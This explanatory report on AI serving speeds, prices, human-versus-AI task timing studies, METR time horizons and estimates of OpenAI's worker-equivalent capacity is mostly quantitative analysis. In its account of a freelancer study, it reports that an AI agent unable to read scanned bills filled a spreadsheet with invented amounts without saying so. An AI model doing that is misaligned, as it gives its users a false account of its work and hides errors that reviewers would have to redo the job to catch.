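New hardware could leave more room to speed up a single instance. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI development scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) imagines 1,000 specialised chips from 2027 running a model with 10 trillion weights. They could run 440,000 instances at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 instances at 1,350. Each of the faster instances runs 30 times as fast and replaces 440 slower ones, whereas under Steinhardt's rule it would replace only 164. Dean also assumes that the chips communicate without delay, so the real trade-off would probably be worse.

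### Speeds and prices in late 2026

Standard services for the leading models of the second half of 2026 mostly run at 45 to 80 tokens a second. GPT-6 Astra is near the bottom of that range and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is near the top. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are between them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 tokens a second for Opus 5.

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell fast modes that they say are "up to 2.5 times" faster. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, its version is the same model with the same abilities, run in a faster configuration. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* says this configuration allocates more computing power to each request, which would be consistent with either smaller batches or more chips per copy of the model. The higher speed applies to output tokens, not to the time to first token. But because hidden reasoning consists of output tokens, a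 user should see the first word of the answer sooner.

The price of this speed has fallen sharply. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it charged six times the normal rate (Willison, 2026). By late 2026, fast mode usually cost twice the standard rate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $40 per million output tokens for standard service and $80 for fast mode. For GPT-6 Astra, CloudZero's *GPT-6 pricing* lists $50 and $100, plus $25 for batch processing of work that can wait. Customers can therefore pay four times as much for the same tokens depending on how soon they want them. If prices followed costs, Steinhardt's rule would give a customer who pays double four times the speed, but fast mode offers only 2.5 times. Prices also include profit, so they are only a rough check on the rule.

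Buyers may not get the full 2.5-fold speedup either. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 tokens a second on live traffic through Vercel. That is 1.7 to 1.9 times the standard speeds that Artificial Analysis measured, although the two companies' methods may differ. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees just over 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, only slightly more than the 75 that Artificial Analysis recorded on the standard service. It is safer to base a forecast on a speed measured on the service in question than on the standard speed multiplied by 2.5.

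### Chips built for speed

Cerebras and Groq design chips that keep a model's weights in SRAM, on-chip memory that is much faster than a GPU's main memory but holds far less. Dean lists the Cerebras WSE-3, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second, nearly 6,000 times that of an H100. It holds 44 gigabytes, about half as much as an H100, and costs $2 million to $3 million, while an H100 costs about $40,000. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill 37 wafers, which would cost $74 million to $111 million. Each Groq chip holds very little, so an operator has to divide a model into stages and pass the work along a chain of chips.

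Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* cites a demonstration from around 2025 in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second. That is ten times the speed in Erdil's 2024 data, where the fastest service on Nvidia chips ran a model of that size at about 150. Memory bandwidth alone would allow much more. At two bytes per weight, the Cerebras wafers could read the whole model in 6.7 microseconds, fast enough for 150,000 tokens a second. The demonstration reached 1% of that, so other delays must have taken up nearly all the time.

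Gwern sees this gap as an opportunity. The task in the demonstration took 1,500 milliseconds, and Gwern would not be surprised to see it done in about 10. The essay proposes to get there by combining many improvements:

- programming languages that express a whole program in a handful of tokens
- shorter reasoning, or reasoning that the model has learned to do internally without writing it out
- smaller models with fewer, wider layers
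- chips with one model's weights built into the circuits, running at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling

Gwern cites virtual-reality headsets as evidence that 10 milliseconds is a realistic span for complex computing. The headsets draw a new view of a scene every 10 milliseconds, on battery power.

No law of physics rules this out, but faster chips alone would not be enough. At 1,500 tokens a second, a model can generate up to 2,250 tokens during a 1,500-millisecond task. Generating them one after another in 10 milliseconds would leave 4.4 microseconds per token, or 55 nanoseconds for each of a Llama 70B model's 80 layers. A single hop between Nvidia chips takes about 1,000 nanoseconds. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from generating fewer tokens in sequence and using models with fewer layers. Gwern's estimate depends on whether a model cut down that far could still write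 the same program, which is unknown. Gwern also doubts that anyone would often need a complicated program within milliseconds, except in contests such as high-frequency trading, where a slightly faster competitor can take most of the profit.

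## Timing people and AI on the same tasks

Researchers give people and AI systems the same task and time both to find out how long a model takes to produce work that someone would accept. Depending on what the researchers count, a single study can find both that a model works 327 times as fast as an expert and that an expert who uses it finishes later than one who doesn't.

### Choices that change the ratio

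An AI's measured speed advantage can change several-fold depending on which people are timed. In 2025, METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If an AI needs half an hour for a fix that takes a maintainer an hour, it is twice as fast as the maintainer and 10 to 36 times as fast as a contractor. The right comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the work, which is the maintainer if the company already has one and the contractor if it would have to hire someone new.

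Pay and tools also affect how long people take. People paid by the hour have little reason to hurry, while those paid a fixed fee have a reason to stop at the first acceptable version. If people are allowed to use AI, the experiment no longer measures unaided human speed, though it may come closer to how they really work.

The cost of each success should include failed attempts, because somebody pays for them. According to Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, the technology news site VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in a real program and gave four models three attempts at each. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of its 15 attempts for about $89, or $8.90 per success. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in nine for $29, or $3.22 each, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in four for about $1, or 25 cents each. These figures leave out the cost of telling good fixes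 from bad ones. If checking each attempt takes $10 worth of someone's time, the cost per success rises to about $24 for Fable, $20 for Opus and $38 for DeepSeek, which goes from the cheapest of the three to the most expensive.

Researchers also have to hold time, money or quality equal for people and AI. Only equal quality gives a speed ratio directly. With equal time or money, researchers measure the difference in how much people and AI achieve, and which of them achieves more can change as the budget grows.

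### A formula for turnaround with checking

Suppose an AI takes time $a$ to produce a result, a person takes time $c$ to check it, and the result is good enough with probability $p$. If it isn't, the person does the whole task by hand, which takes time $h$. The expected turnaround is

$$E[T] = a + c + (1-p)\,h.$$

In the consultancy example, the analyst needs 32 working hours for the report and the AI drafts it in 32 minutes, which makes the AI 60 times as fast. Suppose that checking a draft takes four hours and that 60% of drafts are good enough. Then

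$$E[T] = 0.53 + 4 + 0.4 \times 32 = 17.3\ \text{hours},$$

and the AI route is only 1.8 times as fast. The table shows what happens if the consultancy improves one thing at a time.

| Change | Expected hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 1.8 |
| AI drafts ten times faster | 16.9 | 1.9 |
| Checking takes two hours instead of four | 15.3 | 2.1 |
| 80% of drafts are good enough | 10.9 | 2.9 |

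The AI saves time only if $p$ is greater than $(a+c)/h$, which here is 14%. Above that threshold, trying again is also faster on average than redoing the work by hand. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, repeating until one passes takes $(a+c)/p$ on average, or 7.6 hours, for a speed-up of 4.2. That assumption is optimistic, since a model that lacks a skill the task requires will probably keep failing.

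The formula also assumes that the checker catches every failure. Where a bad draft needs only a repair, the repair time should replace $h$.

### Office work with and without review

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), used this method to study professional work. It collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' results with a professional's without being told which was which. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes.

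| Model | Share of results rated better than the expert's | Speed-up without review | One attempt, then redo by hand | Repeat until a result wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5's speed-up of 90 means that it took about 4.5 minutes per task. With review and rework, the expected time is $4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 = 360$ minutes, which gives the speed-up of 1.12. GPT-4o was the fastest model but the least useful. An expert using it would have spent so long reviewing failures that the job would have taken longer than without AI.

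The cost savings shrank in the same way. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than an expert before review, but only 1.18 times cheaper with one reviewed attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts.

These results are for 2025 models, and later ones do better work. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the model scored 1,846 points on a newer version of the test, against 1,735 for Claude Fable 5.1. Those scores don't convert into a win rate against experts, but the formula still limits the possible speed-up. Even if a model as fast as GPT-5 won every time, 109 minutes of review would keep the speed-up to $404/113.5$, or about 3.6. A larger speed-up would require faster review or no review at all.

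Several features of the study make the AI look slower than it might be in practice. A result counted as a success only if the grader preferred it to the expert's. Graders most often rated GPT-5's losing results "acceptable but subpar", and a busy manager might have used many of them. The graders were comparing two or more pieces of work, which probably takes longer than checking one. The human route also includes no review, although a supervisor would often check an employee's work. If every piece of human work also needed 109 minutes of review, GPT-5's speed-up with one attempt would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

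Other features of the study favor the AI. The 1.39 figure for repeated attempts is calculated from one average win rate, but models won less often on longer tasks, and retrying a task the model can't do only wastes reviewers' time. The prompts supplied all the necessary context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut some of it. The formula also leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that reviewers miss. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The human times could be too high or too low, because the professionals estimated their own and other experts only checked whether the estimates were reasonable.

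Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people at work instead of asking them how long it took. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four AI agents. On tasks that both sides completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, so they were about 8.5 times as fast. The abstract says "88.3% faster", which is easy to misread as less than twice as fast. With failures included, the agents took 88.6% less time. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools, so the human times don't all represent unaided work.

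The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's, and some of their failures would be hard to spot. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible made-up amounts and didn't mention it. Someone who only glanced at the spreadsheet would have accepted it, and catching the error would require going back to the bills, which is most of the original job. For work like this, $c$ can approach $h$, so even a fast agent saves almost no time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task and two of the agents cost $0.94 and $2.39, but the agents' figures don't include the cost of anyone's time for checking.

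### Research under a fixed budget

Research tasks often have no definite end point, only better or worse results, so experimenters tend to fix the time allowed and compare scores. In METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, whether humans or AI did better depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high.

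Those agents are long out of date, but METR found a similar pattern in 2026 when it compared people and AI by cost instead of time. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By METR's estimate, which it calls very uncertain, each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models started from an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought about 4%. AI gave better value than people only below the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the two give equal value, which was between $0 and $3,300 depending on the model.

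The essay *Does AI speed up research?* explains this pattern by comparing the agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the low branches. It estimates that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of professional work, but that running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. If that is right, dividing a week by the agent's running time would overstate how fast it does research, because the agent could not produce a second week's worth of improvements at the same pace.

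In a newer experiment, AI came out ahead on a larger budget, by a different measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. Each model was given eight open-ended problems from AI development. The model proposed experiments, and a fixed coding agent ran them and reported the results, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. The human benchmark was the best expert attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts with at least two per problem.

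Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert benchmark, measured by the amount of experimental computing needed to reach a given score. If an expert's experiments used 20 chip-hours to reach that score, Opus 5.5 would need about 8.7. Each Opus 5.5 attempt cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

TasteVal therefore measures compute efficiency, not elapsed time. The figure of 2.3 excludes the time the expert or the model spent thinking and the time the coding agent took to write the programs. The saving of 11.3 chip-hours would equal 11.3 hours of elapsed time if the experiments ran one after another on a single chip, but it might be only minutes on a large cluster. The saving matters most to laboratories that don't have enough chips to test all their researchers' ideas.

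The 95% confidence interval for the 2.3 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 could be only slightly better than the best expert or more than four times as efficient. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that the problems were chosen to give quick, easily checked results and that the experts may not represent the most experienced researchers. The experts came from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, though, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). The tasks also didn't require choosing which problem was worth studying, which is a large part of research.

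The trend depends heavily on the measure. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), while their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns could explain the gap. Suppose each doubling of computing adds five points to a score. A model that scores five points higher on the same budget can then match its predecessor's score with half the computing, so a modest gain in results counts as a doubling of efficiency. The efficiency trend is useful for forecasting how far a fixed stock of chips will go, but research results have not improved at the same pace.

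### How METR estimates time horizons

METR also times people and tests AI on the same tasks, but it uses the human times to measure how difficult the tasks are. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and in the longest, an expert has eight hours to make progress on a research problem, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. AI models then attempt the tasks, and a program scores the results.

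For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}},$$

where $H$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is then four hours, a quarter of the 50% one. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simpler model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. That would put the 80% horizon at about 32% of the 50% one, or a little over five hours in this example.

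The gap matters to anyone who needs reliable work. When METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% was a low bar and that the 80% results were much less dramatic. He is right that readers can learn little about reliability from the headline figure. It can still be useful when checking is quick, since the turnaround formula shows that an AI with a 50% success rate can then save a lot of time.

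Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR added longer tasks in an early 2026 update and found faster growth, with the horizon doubling every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and every three months for those from 2025 alone. At a doubling time of three and a half months, the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate.

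The recent rate is uncertain because the tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is two doublings in six months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours the doubling time between the two models would be about eight months, and at 66 hours it would be about six weeks. A trend fitted to many models is steadier than a comparison of two, but it still depends on these noisy recent estimates. Given METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours, there is no reliable doubling time for the models of late 2026.

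The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and OpenAI's o1 (40 minutes) fell in the 2-to-30-minute range, so it probably exaggerates how much the models improved. This doesn't apply to the jump from 3 to 12 hours, which is outside that range.

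Critics also doubt that the horizons carry over to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative, and points out that METR's tasks involve no other agents and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports much shorter horizons on real research tasks, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Horizons could be growing quickly on self-contained software tasks even if they are growing more slowly on messy work.

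### What a time horizon adds to a speed estimate

METR found that agents are typically several times faster than people in the runs used to estimate time horizons, but this comparison excludes failed runs and, because scoring is automatic, the time a person would spend checking the work. The time horizon helps account for failures because it gives a success probability $p$ for each task length. The table below combines these probabilities with an assumed speed for a model with a 16-hour horizon and $\beta = 1$. It assumes that the model works five times as fast as a person, that checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, and that a person redoes every failed task by hand.

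| Human time for the task | Chance of success | Speed-up with checking and rework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 2.8 |
| 4 hours | 80% | 2.0 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 1.25 |
| 64 hours | 20% | 0.91 |

Under these assumptions, the AI saves time on tasks of up to about 37 hours and wastes it on longer ones. If its time horizon doubled to 32 hours, the 64-hour task would just break even, at 1.03, so a longer horizon can shorten turnaround without any change in serial speed. The inputs are only illustrative, and an estimate for real tasks would require measuring the AI's running time, the checking time and the success rate on those tasks. The same runs can also supply the number of tokens per human-hour.

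### Why single successes mislead

On October 16, 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had solved a 25-year-old puzzle in cryptography in under half an hour. The puzzle was the origin of the seeds, the arbitrary numbers behind a family of elliptic curves that protect much of the web's traffic. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. The main lead at the time was a story that an NSA employee had produced the seeds by scrambling a joke phrase.

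Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that the model set the joke phrase aside and guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. It then wrote a program to compare 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds. In several seeds, the leading bits of every 32-bit block were zero, which is typical of the lrand48 generator. The model reconstructed the generator's internal state, ran it backwards, and recovered ten starting times, all of them real dates between May 1997 and April 1998. Valsorda confirmed the result. The origin of one other seed remains unexplained.

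Nobody spent 25 years working on the puzzle, so dividing 25 years by Claude's half hour, which gives about 440,000, overstates how much faster Claude was than people. We don't know how long people actually worked on it, and some of that time went into guessing joke phrases. A fair comparison would use the time a good cryptographer would need after deciding to test old random number generators, which might be days or weeks.

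The half hour has the opposite problem, because it is the length of one successful run. Anthropic had good reason to announce this result but no reason to announce puzzles its model failed to solve. If the model solved one such puzzle in 100, and every attempt took half an hour, each solution would take 50 hours of running time on average. Checking would add little time in this case, because anyone can run the generator from the recovered dates and compare the output. If wrong answers looked plausible, someone would also have to examine the other 99 answers.

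Some success stories include no measured human time. Business Today reports that an early tester of Opus 5.5 moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, a job that could have taken a team of engineers several weeks. Nobody timed such a team, and the article doesn't give the team's size.

A success is much more informative when the number of attempts is also reported. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average budget of three hours of computing per question. If that average covers all 500, the total was 1,500 hours, or about 17 hours for each problem solved. This is a usable estimate of the AI's time, but there is no human time to compare it with because no mathematician had solved these problems.

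## Estimating how many instances can run and what their work costs

Tokens per human-hour can be used to estimate both how many people's work a stock of chips can match and what that work costs. Suppose the chips produce $S$ tokens a day at a price of $P$ per token, and the AI uses $\tau$ tokens to do work that takes a person one hour. With a working day of eight hours, the number of worker-equivalents $N$ and the cost $C$ of an hour's work are

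$$N = \frac{S}{8\tau}, \qquad C = \tau P.$$

If the AI needs ten times as many tokens for the same work, the chips can do the work of a tenth as many people, and an hour's worth of human work costs ten times as much to do with AI.

The consultancy example uses an invented figure of 133,000 tokens for a draft that would take an analyst 32 hours, or about 4,200 tokens per human-hour. At that rate, a company producing a trillion tokens a day could match the output of 30 million analysts, and at $10 per million tokens, an hour of an analyst's work would cost about four cents. The task in this example is mostly writing, however, and an agent that searches through files and reruns its tests can easily use 100 times as many tokens per human-hour.

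### Epoch's estimate for OpenAI

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated how many people's work OpenAI could match on the tasks that its model GPT-5 could already do.

They started with the chips. From press reports, they estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100 equivalents and used about 44% of them for inference, which is about 480,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If all 480,000 ran at full capacity, they would do

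$$480{,}000 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400 \approx 8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP a day}.$$

Chips running language models spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed that they achieve only 5% to 30% of their capacity. About 12% gives the post's figure of $10^{25}$ FLOP a day. (The match is approximate, because the post also allows for faster 4-bit arithmetic on newer chips.)

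OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, so Epoch guessed that the model uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, that is 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing $10^{25}$ FLOP a day by those figures gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch's post rounds to 10 to 100 trillion.

The 'second way to estimate the token count uses message volume instead of chips. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, the number would have reached about 4 billion by September. Epoch assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, which makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and added a quarter for developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), for a total of 20 trillion. The weakest assumption is the 4,000 tokens per message. That is about 3,000 words, which is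 long for a chat reply, though hidden reasoning could account for much of it.

Combining the two routes gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so an estimate of this size is plausible. OpenAI's revenue provides another rough check. In August 2025 it was running at $13 billion a year, or $36 million a day, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Spread over 19 trillion tokens, that is a little under $2 per million, compared with GPT-5's list price of $10 per million output tokens. This is believable for a company with very many free users, but it means customers were not buying most of those tokens at the list price.

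### From tokens to workers

Epoch converted the tokens into an equivalent number of human workers in two ways. The first uses the human thinking rate of 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour.

| Basis | Tokens per human-hour | Worker-equivalents from 19 trillion tokens a day | Cost of an hour's work at $10 per million tokens |
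|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 30,000 | 79 million | $0.30 |
| METR tasks, low | 100,000 | 24 million | $1 |
| METR tasks, high | 1,000,000 | 2.4 million | $10 |

The first conversion treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI did not rely on that assumption, or on METR's tasks alone, because the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to do an hour of human work varies with the task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person would at the human thinking rate. The combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. Seven million workers corresponds to about 340,000 tokens per human-hour, close to the figure from the METR tasks alone.

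The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom. Most of that spread comes from three of the four main assumptions.

| Assumption | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total stock, in H100 equivalents | 800,000 | 1.4 million | 1.8 |
| Share of the chips' capacity achieved | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| FLOP per token | 100 billion | 600 billion | 6 |
| Tokens for a day's human work | 240,000 | 8 million | 33 |

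The message count helps with the first three rows because it estimates the number of tokens without using those quantities. It doesn't help with the fourth, which is the largest source of uncertainty, so better information about chips would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Counting the tokens a model uses on a few dozen bookkeeping or programming jobs would be more useful for estimating how many bookkeepers or programmers a company's chips could match.

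Even a precise count would cover only work that GPT-5 can do, so seven million worker-equivalents can't fill seven million jobs if each job includes tasks that the model fails at.

### Counting brains instead of tokens

Some forecasters divide the available computing power by that of a human brain. At the common estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for a brain, OpenAI's chips amount to

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{15} \times 86{,}400} \approx 116{,}000\ \text{brains}.$$

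Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says it is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. That is a mistake, since its estimate of 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000. A factor of 500 would require a token-based estimate of about 58 million workers. The post's subtitle refers to "tens of millions of digital workers", so the 500 may come from an earlier version of the calculation.

The comparison also has the 116,000 brains running around the clock, while each of the 7 million workers works eight hours a day. If the brains worked eight hours too, the same chips would match 347,000 of them, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20. Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from about $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second, which would put the number of eight-hour brains anywhere from 3.5 million down to 3,500.

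The rest of the gap arises because GPT-5 uses much less arithmetic than people attribute to the brain. GPT-5 needs between 0.8 and 5 trillion FLOP/s to produce tokens at the human thinking rate of about eight a second, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than the brain estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. For tasks that a current model can do, the token count is the better guide because it is based on the computation the model actually uses. The brain figure is more often useful for imagined systems that can do everything a person can, which have no tokens to count yet. Nobody knows whether such a system would need as much arithmetic as a brain.

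### Instances, workers and shifts

The number of instances running can differ from the number of human workers they are equivalent to. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, so if each instance produces 50 tokens a second, about 4.4 million instances are running at any moment. Each produces 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours. That is 18 days' work at the human thinking rate, but between half a day's and five days' work on METR's tasks. The 4.4 million instances can therefore count as anywhere from 2.4 million to 79 million workers, depending on how tokens are converted into human work.

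Epoch's calculation already accounts for AI running around the clock, because it divides 24 hours of output by the tokens for an eight-hour workday. Multiplying the result by three for night shifts would count that advantage twice. The calculation does not account for weekends, though. Chips run seven days a week and most employees work five, so 7 million workers on a daily count become 9.8 million on a weekly one.

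Not every estimate accounts for chips running longer hours than people work. The essay *Compute as People* starts from METR data in which $80 of model use matched about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. It puts the price of renting an H100 from Amazon at about twice that, so half an hour of an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour. At the end of 2024, the world had Nvidia chips equivalent to about 4 million H100s, enough to do 8 million hours of human work every hour. The essay compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could add only about 1% to them. But the chips can run around the clock, so they could do as much work as 24 million people working eight-hour days, or 34 million working 40-hour weeks. That raises the share to roughly 2% to 3%.

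The essay's conversion is also sensitive to the rental price. At the $2 an hour that Erdil used, $6 would pay for three hours of an H100, and the world's chips would supply only 1.3 million hours of work per hour. But the $6 is what a customer pays for tokens, including the seller's profit, so the computing itself costs less.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026. It allots each one 57.6 million output tokens per 160-hour month, which is what one instance writes in that time at 100 tokens a second. The unit is therefore closer to an agent-workday than to a worker-equivalent. One of the paper's three methods starts from the $90 billion a year that customers were paying AI providers, so it measures the work customers buy rather than the work the chips could do. Epoch's total is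 almost the same but covers only one company, so the agreement is a coincidence.

### An update with newer figures

The worker counts below are a new calculation from Epoch AI's revised figures for OpenAI's chips, not a published estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate relies mainly on OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025, which leaves about 870,000 H100 equivalents for inference, 1.8 times the earlier figure.

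No disclosure covers the end of 2026 yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's computing capacity will grow about fourfold during the year. The table applies that growth and otherwise uses the same values as for GPT-5.

| | Autumn 2025 (Epoch) | End of 2025 | End of 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total H100 equivalents | 1.1 million | 1.74 million | 7 million |
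| Share used for inference | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Tokens a day | 19 trillion | 35 trillion | 138 trillion |
| Worker-equivalents | 7 million | 13 million | 51 million |

This estimate is at least as uncertain as Epoch's original. Multiplying both ends of Epoch's interval by 1.8 gives a range of roughly 700,000 to 550 million for the end of 2025.

The last column is the least reliable because OpenAI now sells GPT-6 models, which may need more or less arithmetic per token than GPT-5 and more or fewer tokens per human-hour. H100 equivalents measure only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed, but other hardware features also affect how many agents it can run. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's chips improved in the same way, the projection should be about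 1.8 times as high, or 90 million.

A company partly chooses how much of its chip stock to use for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic used at most 27% of its computing budget to serve customers in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI had used that share at the end of 2025, it would have had about 470,000 H100 equivalents for customers, and the estimate would again be 7 million workers. If it had used every chip for inference, the estimate would have been 25 million.

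Judging by revenue, customers seem to pay for much less work than the projection allows. According to You and Bye, OpenAI's revenue had passed a rate of $40 billion a year, or $110 million a day, by August 2026. If an hour of work costs $1 to $10, a worker-equivalent costs $8 to $80 a day, so that revenue would pay for 1.4 to 14 million worker-equivalents. The projection of 51 million could still be right as a measure of capacity, since free users also take up chips. But it could equally be too high, because an hour of useful work may now take more tokens than it did with GPT-5.

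### What an hour of AI work costs

Epoch AI compares the cost of an hour's debugging by GPT-5 and by a software engineer. GPT-5's tokens would cost $1 to $10 and the engineer would earn $50 to $100, so the AI is 5 to 100 times cheaper. *Compute as People* quotes an earlier METR finding that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of a human expert's pay, which METR set at about $144 an hour.

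Neither comparison includes the cost of failures or checking. Suppose an engineer paid $75 an hour would take an hour to do a job without AI. An AI attempt costs $5 in tokens and takes the engineer 15 minutes to check, and half of the attempts fail, leaving the engineer to do the whole job. The expected cost is then $5 + $18.75 + $37.50, or about $61. That is 18% less than the $75 the job would cost without AI, and free tokens would save only another $5.

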